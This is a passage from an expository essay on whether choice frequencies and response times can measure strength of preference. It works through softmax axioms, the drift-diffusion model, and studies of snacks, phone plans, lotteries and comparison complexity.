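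The utility of b is 1/3 at five seconds and 2/6, or 1/3, at fifteen. If the two deadlines had given clearly different values, the observer would have had to reject the model. The noise levels are 1/3 and 1/6 because the unit of utility is now three times as large. Only their ratio is meaningful, since doubling all utilities and all noise levels leaves every frequency unchanged.

It may seem difficult to observe choices with no deliberation at all. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues imagine a trader who must pick an investment without looking at his terminal, and they allow for the moment, probably less than a second, that he needs to consult his memory. In fact, the baseline can be quite rough. If it already includes some deliberation, at noise level λ(r), the measured change in log-odds is

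(u(a) − u(b)) × (1/λ(t) − 1/λ(r)),

which is still proportional to the utility difference. Any two deadlines are therefore enough to recover utility, provided that the noise is lower at the longer one. In the table, the log-odds rise by 2, 1 and 3 between five and fifteen seconds, which are again the right proportions.

With only three yoghurts, however, the consistency axioms do not guarantee that the scales agree. If the log-odds of a over b at fifteen seconds were 3, the weights would be 3, 2 and 5. Both axioms would hold, because the preference order and ease ranking would be the same as at five seconds. But the gap between a and b would fall from twice the gap between b and c to 1.5 times. The proof rules this out by using options in between, which this example lacks.

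For such cases, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues offer a stronger axiom, *Constant Relative Ease of Comparison*. If one choice is twice as easy as another at one deadline, it must be twice as easy at every deadline. This axiom, together with positive frequencies, the Choice Axiom and Preference Consistency, is equivalent to softmax for any set of three or more options, connected or not. The result can also be adapted to conditions other than deadlines, such as different locations, or survey answers and actual purchases. But the observer has to assume that ratios of ease stay constant, whereas in the original theorem this follows from rankings alone.

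Even the person sampling QR codes breaks the stronger axiom slightly. With 100 squares, her log-odds for 248 against 229 and for 248 against 242 are 0.99 and 0.31, a ratio of 3.2. With 1,000 squares, they are 3.60 and 0.99, a ratio of 3.6. Her sampling errors are close to normal, as in probit, so her log-odds are not exactly additive and the Choice Axiom does not hold exactly either. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe a more general model in which frequencies rise with differences in utility and in initial bias, but they do not specify a formula. They leave open which axioms would characterise the model.

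### Near-duplicate options

The Choice Axiom makes implausible predictions when options are nearly the same. Suppose a customer takes pasta and curry in a red bowl equally often. The canteen then starts serving the same curry in blue bowls too. She doesn't care about the colour, so we would expect her to take pasta half the time, as before, and each bowl of curry a quarter of the time. But this changes the odds of red-bowl curry to pasta from 1:1 to 1:2, which the axiom forbids. It requires all three to have a share of one third. Under the axiom, the canteen could make pasta's share as small as it liked by adding more colours.

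Since ease concerns only two options at a time, an observer could avoid this problem by never offering more than two. She would then need only the weaker condition that the log-odds of choosing A over C equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. Two identical curries and pasta satisfy this condition, because the log-odds between the curries are zero and each curry has the same log-odds against pasta.

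Softmax utility may not fit choices involving curries that differ slightly. Suppose there is no initial bias and one of two portions of curry is a little larger. The customer chooses the larger portion over the smaller 95% of the time, which gives log-odds of 2.94. She chooses the larger over pasta 52% of the time and the smaller over pasta 48% of the time, which implies a log-odds difference of only 0.16 between the two portions. No softmax utility fits all three frequencies. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues acknowledge that similarity is important and that they leave it out, and they point to a model by Paulo Natenzon that includes it.

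### Does relative difficulty stay fixed?

Ease Consistency is most plausible when all the evidence is of one kind. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe people who see a QR code and choose to be paid for either its black squares or its white ones. The larger the black majority, the more often they should choose black, whatever the deadline. Perceptual experiments support this, from Thurstone's work in 1929 to recent studies in which humans, rats and pigeons judge the movement of random dots.

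Most options have several features, and some take longer to assess than others. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite studies of food choice in which the importance of different features depends on how much time people have. Their model assigns what a shopper sees immediately to the initial bias. Features that take longer to check must enter through utility, and the model has them all take effect at the same rate, even if one takes three seconds to check and another takes thirty.

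Suppose a shopper compares two yoghurts that differ moderately in sugar, which the labels state in large type. Two others differ in an additive that she cares about much more, but which appears only in small print on the back. After three seconds of deliberation, the first choice is easier, but after thirty, the second is easier. Ease Consistency therefore fails, even though her tastes have not changed and she has not reversed any preference.

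The Choice Axiom could still provide a scale at each deadline, but the observer would have to decide which one to trust. The three-second scale largely leaves out the additive. The thirty-second scale is better, and an even longer deadline might be better still, but mistakes eventually become too rare to measure. The deadline must be long enough for her to consider everything she cares about and short enough that she still makes mistakes, and for some choices there may be no such deadline.

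If the rankings do agree across deadlines, something stable lies behind her choices, but it need not be strength of preference. In the QR example, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues allow utility to be any increasing function of the number of black squares. Imagine that one person values every euro equally, while another needs 240 euros to pay a debt and cares little about any more. The second person prefers 242 squares to 229 far more strongly than she prefers 248 to 242, and these strengths differ much less for the first person. But if both sample the same number of squares and take the code whose sample has more black ones, they make the same mistakes equally often. Their choice frequencies reflect how hard it is to tell the codes apart, and an observer would assign both people the same utility scale.

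## Response times as a measure of ease

People usually decide for themselves how long to deliberate, unless an experimenter sets a deadline. The time they take may show how easy the choice was. The hypothesis is that response time falls as the utility difference between the options grows.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues trace this pattern to a 1937 study in which people chose between colours. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, cite newer evidence from outside the laboratory, such as journal editors who take longer over papers close to the borderline for acceptance. The pattern looks odd to an economist, because people spend the most time where a mistake would matter least. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that people have to find out how much the options differ, and that discovering indifference takes longer than recognising a clear preference.

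### Axioms for response times

Echenique and Saito (2017), in *Response Time and Utility*, work out what the hypothesis implies for data. They write t(a,b) for the time a person takes to choose a over b. They then ask when there are a utility function u and a decreasing function f such that, whenever she chooses a over b,

f(t(a,b)) = u(a) − u(b).

The function f converts seconds into utility differences, and the observer does not know its shape in advance. Echenique and Saito use six axioms:

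- *Completeness* and *Transitivity*: her choices rank all the options, without ties.
- *Decreasing Monotonicity*: if she chooses a over b and b over c, choosing a over c takes her less time than either of the other two choices.
- *Time Transitivity*: if choosing a over b takes no longer than choosing a′ over b′, and b over c no longer than b′ over c′, then a over c takes no longer than a′ over c′.
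- *Richness*: if one choice is faster than another, replacing either of its options with a suitable third option makes the two equally slow.
- *Decreasing Archimedean*: however slow a choice is, enough steps of that size add up to a choice faster than any given one.

Decreasing Monotonicity and Time Transitivity use response times to restate Suppes and Winet's requirements that a gap be larger than any gap inside it and that adjacent gaps add up. If the last two axioms hold, the first four hold exactly when u and f exist. Utility is then unique except for the choice of zero and unit, and choosing the unit also fixes f.

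The observer can therefore infer how response time relates to utility difference from the choices themselves, without assuming that half the time means twice the difference. Suppose someone takes four seconds to choose a over b, four to choose b over c, and three to choose a over c. The equal times imply that the first two utility differences are equal, so the difference between a and c is twice as large as either. A three-second choice therefore indicates twice the utility difference that a four-second choice does. Response times for choices among further options would reveal the rest of f.

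Suppes and Winet's Archimedean axiom requires only that an observer can divide any gap into small enough steps. Echenique and Saito's is more demanding and implies that there is no fastest choice, so there must always be options even further apart. But real response times have a lower limit, because people need time to read the options and press a button.

The theorem also does not explain why people should choose faster when the options differ more in utility. Reversing the inequalities gives an equally good theorem in which response time *rises* with the utility difference. Echenique and Saito imagine someone who knows how much two options differ but not which is better, and who decides quickly when the difference is small because a mistake would hardly matter. Three options are enough to tell the two versions apart, since choosing the best over the worst must be the fastest of the three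 pairwise choices in the original version and the slowest in the reversed one.

For finite data, Echenique and Saito replace the richness axioms with a condition about round trips. The altered ranking of outings from an earlier section, which no utility function fits, shows how it works. The friend prefers the movie to the concert, the concert to the museum and the museum to the hike, and she takes these times to choose:

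| Choice | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Concert over hike | 2 |
| Movie over museum | 3 |
| Movie over concert | 4 |
| Museum over hike | 5 |

Suppose she now swaps the movie for the museum, the museum for the hike, the hike for the concert and the concert for the movie. The first two swaps are losses and the last two are gains. If faster choices involve larger differences, the two-second gain is larger than the three-second loss, and the four-second gain is larger than the five-second loss, so she should end up better off. But she is back at the movie, so she can't be better off, which is a contradiction.

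Echenique and Saito prove that finite data fit some utility function if and only if they contain no round trip of this kind. If some pairs are missing from the data, the condition applies to sets of several round trips. A computer can check the condition efficiently. Passing the check guarantees that some utility function fits the data, but not that it is unique.

All of these results assume that a person who faces the same two options again will make the same choice in the same amount of time. Echenique and Saito call this an important limitation, since both choices and response times vary in practice.

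### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model allows for this variation and also explains why close options take longer. It describes someone who keeps a running total of noisy evidence, which is positive when the evidence favours a and negative when it favours b. The total starts at zero and rises by an average of d, the *drift*, per unit of time. Random noise with variance 2 per unit of time pushes it up and down. She chooses a if the total reaches a threshold B, and b if it reaches −B. A higher threshold means she is more cautious. In the version relevant here, d = u(a) − u(b).

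Two facts about the running total, Z, give the model's predictions. One is that the average of exp(−dZ) always stays at 1. The drift lowers this average at the rate d², and the noise raises it at the same rate because the exponential curve bends upwards. When she decides, Z is B with probability p and −B with probability 1 − p, so

p·exp(−Bd) + (1 − p)·exp(Bd) = 1.

Solving for p gives the probability that she chooses a:

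p = 1/(1 + exp(−Bd)).

This is the logit model, with log-odds of Bd.

The other fact is that the total rises on average by d per unit of time, so its average value when she decides is d times the mean response time. That average is also pB − (1 − p)B, or B(2p − 1). The mean time is therefore B(2p − 1)/d, which equals

(B/d)·tanh(Bd/2).

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which is zero at zero and approaches 1 for large values. As d approaches zero, the mean time approaches B²/2. The table shows the results for B = 2.

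| Utility difference d | Chooses the better option | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (equally good) | 2.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 1.52 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.96 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.50 |
| 8 | 99.99999% | 0.25 |

The last two rows show what response times can add to choice frequencies. An observer who watched a thousand choices between each of these two pairs would most likely see no mistakes, and so could not tell which utility difference was larger. But the mean times differ by a factor of two. Even with the variation the model predicts between choices, about twenty response times for each pair would usually be enough to distinguish them. For large utility differences, tanh is almost 1 and the mean time is close to B/d, so doubling the difference roughly halves the time.

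These ratios depend on the model. In the main alternatives to it, evidence accumulates separately for each option, and the first option to reach a threshold is chosen. Mayaux notes in *Utility and Contrast in Evidence Accumulation Models* that the common models fit people's choices and response times equally well for a given set of options, but make different quantitative predictions about what happens when the utility of one option changes. An observer who assumes the wrong model could therefore fit the data well and still get the relative sizes of the gaps wrong.

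### Identifying the better option

Without a model of the noise, choice frequencies may not even show which option is better. Suppose a commuter takes the bus on 70% of days and cycles on the other 30%. The bus is better for her by one unit of utility on the days she takes it, and cycling is better by four on the days she cycles. On average, cycling is better by half a unit, because 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. Logit and probit would both imply that she prefers the bus, because they assume symmetric noise and the noise in this case is asymmetric. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that if the noise can have any distribution, frequencies alone cannot establish anything about which option has the higher average utility.

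Response times can help by indicating how large the difference is on each day. If larger differences lead to faster choices, the commuter will decide faster on cycling days, perhaps in one second instead of three. An observer who sees this should hesitate to conclude that she prefers the bus.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turn this idea into a condition. Let p be the frequency with which someone chooses a over b, and let Fₐ(t) and F_b(t) be the shares of her choices of a and of b that take no longer than t. If

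(1 − p)·F_b(t) ≤ p·Fₐ(t) for every time t,

then a is at least as good as b on average. In other words, whatever time limit the observer picks, the person must have chosen a within that limit at least as often as b. The commuter fails this test at two seconds, because by then she has chosen cycling on 30% of days and the bus on none. She also fails the corresponding test for cycling, because at three seconds the bus is ahead by 70% to 30%. The observer therefore draws no conclusion, which is better than drawing the wrong one.

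The condition works because response times indicate the sizes of utility differences. If a is chosen at least as often as b within every time limit, then differences of at least any given size favour a at least as often as they favour b, so the average difference cannot favour b. The observer needs to know only that larger differences lead to faster choices and that this relation is the same for both options. She does not need to know how many seconds correspond to one unit of utility. The second assumption could fail if, for instance, the button for the bus were easier to reach.

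Benkert and colleagues report that slightly more than 60% of the inconsistent choices in one dataset, collected by John Clithero, reveal a preference by this test. The others may still reflect a preference, but showing this requires further assumptions. In the drift-diffusion model, people take equally long on average to choose the better option and the worse one, and the condition is met whenever p is at least one half. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also prove that the test detects every preference if the noise is symmetric, as it is in logit and probit, so someone who assumes either model can use the test without missing any preferences.

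### From order to strength

This result is ordinal, so it can establish that the commuter prefers the bus to cycling, but not whether that preference is stronger than her preference for the train over walking. Benkert and colleagues explain why comparisons of strength need stronger assumptions. The observer sees utility differences only through an unknown function that links them to response times, and stretching that function stretches all the inferred differences. The observer can therefore learn only what remains true under every version of the function that he considers possible. Knowing the function exactly would let him recover the whole distribution of utility differences, but if he knows only that it is decreasing, he cannot in general tell which of two average differences is larger, because stretching the function can reverse the order of the averages.

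Symmetric noise makes such comparisons possible. Suppose a canteen customer takes curry over pasta on 80% of days, and that the difference in utility varies symmetrically around an average of m. She takes pasta on the 20% of days when the difference is below zero. By symmetry, the difference is above 2m on another 20% of days. She chooses curry fastest on those days, which are a quarter of the days she takes it. So if a quarter of her curry choices take less than four seconds, a four-second choice corresponds to a difference of 2m.

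Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that this percentile, (1 − p)/p, is the right one to compare across pairs. Comparing means or medians can give the wrong answer. Suppose the same customer chooses curry over salad on only 60% of days, because the salad is sometimes excellent and often poor. The correct percentile is now 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. If two thirds of her choices of curry over salad take less than 2.5 seconds, the average gap between curry and salad is larger than the gap between curry and pasta, so she prefers pasta to salad. Under the difference model of choice, she would instead prefer salad to pasta, because the noise is the same for every pair and 60% therefore implies a smaller gap than 80%.

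Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use the percentile to predict choices between options that the observer has not seen paired, but it could also be used to measure cardinal utility. Each pair has one percentile time, which falls as the average utility difference grows. Echenique and Saito's theorem requires such a time for each pair, so with a rich enough set of options, the percentiles would determine average utility up to the choice of zero and unit. The observer must assume that the noise is symmetric and that the same function relates times to utility differences for every pair, but does not have to assume the drift-diffusion model or any other particular process.

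### Three studies of choices and response times

Konovalov and Krajbich asked whether real response times are informative enough to be useful. Their data came from choices between gambles and sure amounts, between $25 now and more money later, and between ways of dividing money with a stranger. They fitted a model to each person's choices with a single parameter, which measured, for example, how much more heavily she weighed losses than gains. For each choice, they also calculated the parameter value at which someone would be indifferent between the options. The further a person's own value was from that point, the stronger they took her preference to be. In every dataset, people were slowest near indifference.

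In one experiment, response times for a single choice revealed some of this information. The 61 participants could accept or refuse an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50, and 44 refused. Although these 44 gave the same answer, those who refused faster tended to be more averse to losses across all 30 choices in the experiment, with a rank correlation of 0.43. The correlation was similar, at 0.41, among the 17 who accepted, but with so few people it could be due to chance.

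Konovalov and Krajbich also estimated people's parameters from response times alone. An ease ranking usually cannot show which option someone prefers, but here we can infer it from how response times change with the amounts of money. If raising the delayed payment from $40 to $50 makes someone slower, she must have been inclined to take the $25 now. The estimates used the slowest tenth of each person's choices, because slow choices occur almost only near indifference, while fast ones can occur at any strength of preference. These estimates had correlations of 0.44 to 0.71 with those based on choices. Fitting a drift-diffusion model with the same threshold for everyone gave lower correlations, of 0.36 to 0.57.

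These correlations are high enough to rank people roughly by patience or loss aversion, but not to measure one utility difference against another. The test is also partly circular as evidence about strength of preference, because the measure of strength came from the same people's choices. It shows that response times are consistent with choices, but showing that both reflect strength of preference would require an independent measure of that strength.

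*Measuring utility with diffusion models* (Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues, 2023) used the formulas derived above to build a utility scale from two datasets. In one, 20 people first learned how often each of six Japanese characters won a fixed reward, from 20% to 80% of the time. They then chose between every pair of characters eight times in each of two sessions. In the other, 70 people chose between grids of six coloured squares, with each colour worth a set number of points.

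If the model holds, the log-odds of choosing a over b should equal the log-odds of a over c plus those of c over b. Observed frequencies never satisfy this exactly, so Berlinghieri and colleagues average the log-odds over every possible third option. They then divide the result by a threshold estimated from the mean response times. The resulting utilities rose almost linearly with the chance of winning and slightly faster than linearly with the number of points, although the method used neither quantity. The near-linear relationship with the chance of winning holds on average, but most individuals' curves were not linear.

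This is good evidence for the scale, but not that the scale comes from response times. The threshold is the same for every pair, so dividing by it changes only the unit of utility. All the ratios between utility differences come from the choice frequencies. The response times provide a separate check on the scale. Mean times fell as the estimated utility difference grew, much as the formula predicts, except in choices between two good options.

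*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* describes a method in which response times do affect the ratios. The method records a choice of a as +1 and a choice of b as −1, so the average choice is 2p − 1. By the derivation above, dividing this average by the mean response time gives d/B. This still holds if the running total starts from a random point, as long as that point is zero on average.

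The paper tests the method on 100 people, each of whom made about 141 choices between money now and $10 later. It fits a drift-diffusion model to each person's first 100 choices and predicts the remaining 40 or so. The predictions were wrong 6.3% of the time with response times and 7.5% without them. This improvement is small, about one more correct prediction for every two people. A rival model, in which the options race separately towards a threshold, was wrong 12.2% of the time.

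Adding response times to the choice data also raised the model's estimate of patience for almost 90% of people. The paper takes the better predictions as a reason to trust these higher estimates. But if the drift-diffusion model were exactly right, adding response times should make the estimates more precise without moving nearly all of them in the same direction. The shift suggests that something besides the utility difference affects either the times or the choices.

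### What else makes a choice fast

Differences in caution can make response times a misleading measure of ease. Someone with a threshold of 1 who is completely indifferent takes 0.5 units of time on average. A more cautious person, with a threshold of 2 and a utility difference of 2, takes 0.96. An observer who compared only their times would think that the indifferent person had the easier choice. Choice frequencies correct this mistake, since the indifferent person chooses each option half the time and the cautious one chooses the better option 98% of the time. With both kinds of data, the observer can separate caution from preference. If B is the threshold and d is the utility difference, the log-odds are Bd and the average choice divided by the mean time is d/B. The product of these two quantities is d², and the first divided by the second is B². When frequencies are too close to 1 for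 the observer to measure the log-odds, she can estimate the threshold from the same person's harder choices.

This correction assumes that a person is equally cautious in all her choices, but she may well take more care when more is at stake. Suppose that her threshold is 2 when choosing between two sandwiches and 4 when choosing between two flats, and that the utility differences are 1 and 2 respectively. She takes 1.52 units of time to choose a sandwich and 2.00 to choose a flat, so the sandwich choice is easier judged by response time. But she chooses the sandwich with higher utility 88% of the time and the flat with higher utility 99.97% of the time, so the flat choice is easier judged by choice frequency. Only the frequencies rank the choices in the same order as the utility differences.

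The threshold may also change during a single choice. In 2018, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki modelled a person who does not know in advance how far apart the options are. If she has deliberated for a long time without a clear result, the options are probably close. A mistake would then matter little, so she has reason to settle for less evidence. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* reports their finding that accuracy rises or falls over time with the threshold, so if the threshold falls, slower choices are less accurate.

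Konovalov and Krajbich's data fit a falling threshold better than a constant one, under which slow and fast choices between the same two options are equally reliable. When people faced the same choice between money now and later a second time, the choices they reversed had originally taken a median of 1.36 seconds, compared with 1.17 for those they repeated. For gambles, the medians were 2.36 and 1.40 seconds. The difference remained after Konovalov and Krajbich adjusted for how close the options were in estimated value. It could also arise because the same pair is harder to compare on some occasions than on others. If the threshold falls in the same way for every pair, a larger utility difference still leads to a faster choice on average, so mean times can still be used to rank utility differences. But the formula for the mean time no longer holds, and ratios calculated from it will be wrong.

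Reading the options and moving a finger also take time. If this delay is the same for every choice, it does not affect which choices are faster, but it distorts the ratios between their times. In the table above, utility differences of 4 and 8 have mean times of 0.50 and 0.25. A delay of 0.30 raises these to 0.80 and 0.55. An observer who ignored the delay would conclude that the second difference was about 1.5 times the first, when it is twice as large. Berlinghieri and colleagues found that allowing for a delay improved the fit of their model.

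A harder problem for the ease proposal is that people choose faster when both options are good. Characters that win 70% and 80% of the time differ by as much as characters that win 20% and 30%, and the utilities that Berlinghieri and colleagues estimated are roughly evenly spaced. Yet people chose faster than the model predicted between the better characters, and also between the most valuable grids of coloured squares. Measuring ease by response time would therefore exaggerate the gaps at the top of the scale. Berlinghieri and colleagues mention greater dopamine activity and shifts of attention between valuable options as possible causes. Response time here depends on the level of the utilities as well as the difference between them, which contradicts the premise that ease depends only on the difference.

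Konovalov and Krajbich note that practice also affects response times, as do complex problems and high stakes. Practice can be especially misleading in experiments that adapt to each person, because the person gets faster even as the options get closer in value. Konovalov and Krajbich therefore left their adaptive experiment out when they estimated preferences from response times alone. A long response time can also mean that someone is reasoning carefully and will end up certain of her answer. Participants in Konovalov and Krajbich's experiments typically decided within one to three seconds, and the results may not extend to choices that people think over for minutes or days.

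### Comparing similar choices

Some of these influences can be measured and removed. Benkert and colleagues adjust for differences in personal speed by also timing a question unrelated to the preference under study, such as the person's age. They divide each response time by the time for that question, which cancels the person's general speed if it multiplies both times by the same factor. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, instead include each person's baseline speed in their model, which they applied to 30 people choosing between mobile phone contracts.

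An observer who can't measure an influence on response times can try to hold it constant, by comparing times only within one person's choices or only between pairs with similar stakes and overall value. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to training AI systems on human judgements. Its method sorts comparisons into groups, such as those made by the same person, and ranks them by response time only within each group. It uses the order of the times but not their size. In simulations where the groups differed in speed, it needed only 61% to 83% as much data to learn preferences as well as the standard method, which uses only choices. In the simulations, response times depended on utility differences by design, so the result shows that the method can cope with differences in speed, but not that real response times reflect strength of preference.

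Comparing only similar choices leaves the ease ranking incomplete. An observer who never compares a choice between sandwiches with a choice between flats cannot learn directly from response times how the two gaps compare. She may be able to connect them through a chain of options in between, if neighbouring groups overlap. Echenique and Saito's condition for missing pairs does not help her, because it still compares every response time in the data with every other. She has to use the linear programme mentioned earlier, and many different scales may fit the comparisons she has kept, as with the treats and the holidays.

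## When easy choices are close and hard choices are not

Choosing six cents over five is easy, although the extra cent hardly matters. Similarly, if one phone plan costs $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte of data and another costs $11.05 plus $3.50, a customer will always choose the first but would barely mind having the second. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one, and dominance can make a choice easy even when the advantage is small.

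Davidson and Marschak, and later Ryan, left dominated options out of their comparisons. An example in Shubatt and Yang (2024), *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, suggests that this is not enough, because the same problem can arise without strict dominance. The example has three phone plans, and the last column of the table adds what each would cost someone who uses 20 gigabytes a month.

| Plan | Monthly fee | Fee per gigabyte | Cost with 20 gigabytes |
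|---|---|---|---|
| A | $11.00 | $3.45 | $80.00 |
| B | $32.00 | $1.60 | $64.00 |
| C | $10.95 | $4.45 | $99.95 |

Plan A does not quite dominate plan C, but it costs only five cents more per month and a dollar less per gigabyte, so this customer can see at a glance that it is better. To compare B with C, she has to weigh an extra $21.05 per month against a saving of $2.85 per gigabyte. This choice is harder even though the gap in value is larger, since B saves her $35.95 compared with C and A saves her only $19.95. The difficulty comes from the trade-off between the two fees, and Shubatt and Yang call this kind of difficulty *comparison complexity*.

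### Dividing the gap by the distance

In Shubatt and Yang's model, a person is unsure how much each option is worth to her. When she compares two options, she gets a noisy impression of which is better, but not of how much better, and she acts on it. The impression is more reliable when this ratio is higher:

|U(x) − U(y)| / d(x,y)

The numerator is the utility difference. U adds up an option's features, each weighted by how much she cares about it. The denominator is the *distance* between the options. It adds up the differences between their features, using the same weights, but counts every difference as positive, whichever option it favours. If one option dominates the other, all the differences favour the same option, so the distance equals the utility difference and the ratio is 1, its maximum.

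The table gives examples with two features that matter equally. The percentages come from a curve that Shubatt and Yang fitted to choices between phone plans. The curve allows for some mistakes even when one option dominates the other.

| Choice | Utility difference | Distance | Ratio | Chooses the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5,5) or (5,4) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 91% |
| (50,50) or (50,40) | 10 | 10 | 1 | 91% |
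| (10,0) or (0,7) | 3 | 17 | 0.18 | 65% |
| (10,0) or (5,3.5) | 1.5 | 8.5 | 0.18 | 65% |

The gap between (5,5) and (5,4) is a third as large as the gap between (10,0) and (0,7). An observer who applied the difference model with logit to the first and third rows would conclude that it is 3.7 times as large, because the log-odds are 2.31 and 0.62.

The size of the utility difference matters little in this model. Let A be the sum of the better option's advantages and D the sum of its drawbacks. The utility difference is A − D and the distance is A + D, so the ratio is (A − D)/(A + D). Multiplying every advantage and drawback by ten leaves the ratio unchanged, which is why the first two rows of the table have the same frequency.

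This undermines the method of building a scale from midpoints. The option (5,3.5) is halfway between (10,0) and (0,7), and choosing between it and (10,0) is as hard as choosing between it and (0,7). But the two choices are also equally hard for (9,0.7), which is much closer to (10,0), and for every other option on the straight line between (10,0) and (0,7). The choice between (10,0) and (5,3.5) is also as hard as the choice between (10,0) and (0,7), even though the first gap lies inside the second. This violates Suppes and Winet's Axiom 8, so no utility function can represent the ease ranking.

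### Tests with phone plans, lotteries and delayed payments

Shubatt and Yang tested their model in an experiment where they knew the value of every option. Participants chose phone plans for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew. The plans had two to four features, such as a device cost, a monthly fee and a Wi-Fi fee. Each participant made 50 choices and had a one-in-two chance of a bonus, which depended on how much money one of these choices saved the customer. The researchers repeated ten of the problems to measure inconsistency.

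When one plan nearly dominated the other, participants changed their answer about 5% of the time. At the lowest ratios, they did so more than four times as often. The share of participants who chose the worse plan also fell as the ratio rose, from 32% at a ratio of 0 to 6% at a ratio of 1 on Shubatt and Yang's fitted line. Controlling for the amount of money at stake did not change this slope. Across the 662 problems, a logit model based only on the difference in value explained 0.1% of the variation in choice frequencies. The ratio explained 32%, or 36% with a more flexible curve.

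These results are strong evidence against the premise that ease depends only on the utility difference. Differences in taste can't explain them, because the experiment fixed the value of every plan and measured inconsistency within each person. However, the participants were calculating someone else's phone bill, so some of the difficulty was arithmetic. The difference in value might also have mattered more if the problems had covered a wider range of savings.

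The difference in value mattered more when people chose for themselves. Shubatt and Yang also analysed more than a million choices between lotteries and about 41,000 choices between payments at different dates. Here they did not know the participants' utilities, so they estimated them from the choices. Models in which choice frequencies depend only on the difference in value explained 54% of the variation for lotteries and 76% for delayed payments. Models that used the ratio explained 72% and 89%. As the ratio fell from its highest to its lowest values, inconsistency rose from 16% to nearly 30% for lotteries and from about 5% to about 20% for delayed payments.

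Response times have the same problem. For phone plans, they were 43% shorter at a ratio of 1 than at a ratio of 0, and controlling for the difference in value again did not change the effect. For delayed payments, the same control cut the ratio's effect by about half, and people also chose faster when the options were further apart in value. Response times therefore seem to reflect both the utility gap and the complexity of the comparison, and how much each matters depends on the kind of choice.

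### Moderate utility

Shubatt and Yang's model is a special case of *moderate utility*, which He and Natenzon study in general form:

p(x,y) = F((u(x) − u(y)) / d(x,y))

F is an increasing function, and d can be any measure of how different two options are, as long as it behaves like distance in space. It must satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning the distance from x to z cannot exceed the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. If all distances are equal, moderate utility reduces to the difference model.

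He and Natenzon illustrate the role of distance with an experiment that Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo published in 1969. Inmates of a Michigan prison saw pairs of rectangles and had to pick the one with the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas but different shapes. The inmates picked the larger rectangle 85% of the time when the other had a similar shape and 67% of the time when it did not. The difference in area was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain why one comparison was easier.

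These frequencies violate strong stochastic transitivity, the condition that Davidson and Marschak tested. If x is the larger rectangle, y the similar one and z the differently shaped one, then p(x,y) is 85% and p(y,z) is 50%, so p(x,z) should be at least 85%. He and Natenzon find similar violations in people's choices between lotteries and in female túngara frogs' choices of mates by their calls. They also cite a 1992 review by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that people frequently violate strong transitivity but often satisfy a weaker condition called *moderate transitivity*. It requires that if p(x,y) and p(y,z) are both at least one half, then p(x,z) is greater than the smaller of them, unless all three are equal. For example, if someone takes x over y 60% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, moderate transitivity requires her to take x over z more than 60% of the time,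 while strong transitivity requires at least 80%.

He and Natenzon prove that the choice frequencies for a finite set of options fit moderate utility if and only if they satisfy moderate transitivity. The main step in one direction is short. Suppose that the ratios for x over y and for y over z are both at least r. Then

u(x) − u(y) ≥ r·d(x,y) and u(y) − u(z) ≥ r·d(y,z).

Adding these gives u(x) − u(z) ≥ r·[d(x,y) + d(y,z)]. By the triangle inequality, the right-hand side is at least r·d(x,z), so the ratio for x over z is also at least r.

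Under moderate utility, choice frequencies still show which of two options is better, because p(x,y) is above one half exactly when u(x) is greater than u(y). They can also show that one comparison is more complex than another. Suppose that

p(x,y) > p(x,z) > p(y,z) ≥ 1/2.

Since p(y,z) is at least one half, y is at least as good as z. The gap between x and z is therefore at least as large as the gap between x and y. Yet the person chooses x over z less consistently than x over y, so the distance between x and z must be larger than that between x and y. This makes {x,z} the harder comparison. The rectangles fit this pattern, with frequencies of 85%, 67% and 50%.

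But the frequencies no longer show how large the gaps are, even when they fit the difference model perfectly. Suppose a canteen customer chooses curry over pasta 73% of the time, pasta over salad 73% of the time and curry over salad 88% of the time. With logit, the log-odds are 1, 1 and 2, so the difference model makes the two smaller gaps equal. Moderate utility with logit also allows the gap between curry and pasta to be twice the gap between pasta and salad:

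| Choice | Log-odds | Gap if all distances are 1 | Other possible gap | Distance for that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry or pasta | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Pasta or salad | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Curry or salad | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

Dividing the gaps in the fourth column by the distances in the fifth gives the same log-odds, and the distances satisfy the triangle inequality. Adding more options does not solve the problem. In their proof, He and Natenzon assign the options utilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on in order of preference, so evenly spaced utilities fit any frequencies that moderate utility can fit, if F and the distances are free to vary.

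He and Natenzon use "strength of preference" for the whole ratio, not for the utility difference alone. Frequencies then measure strength by definition, but these strengths are not additive. In the earlier example, the ratio is 0.18 for (10,0) over (5,3.5), (5,3.5) over (0,7), and (10,0) over (0,7). If these were utility differences, the last would be 0.36, the sum of the other two. This definition therefore keeps the link between strength and ease but does not provide a cardinal scale.

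### Complexity or differences in taste?

Many of the frequencies that suggest comparison complexity pool the choices of different people, who may simply disagree. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, tests how much of the evidence such disagreement can explain. One of the datasets comes from John Clithero, who had 31 people choose once between every pair of 17 snacks. They took KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time and M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time. If these were one person's frequencies, they would show that KitKat and Fruit Snacks are harder to compare than KitKat and M&M's. But a group of people who never hesitate could produce them too:

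| Share of people | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit Snacks |
| 23% | Fruit Snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit Snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
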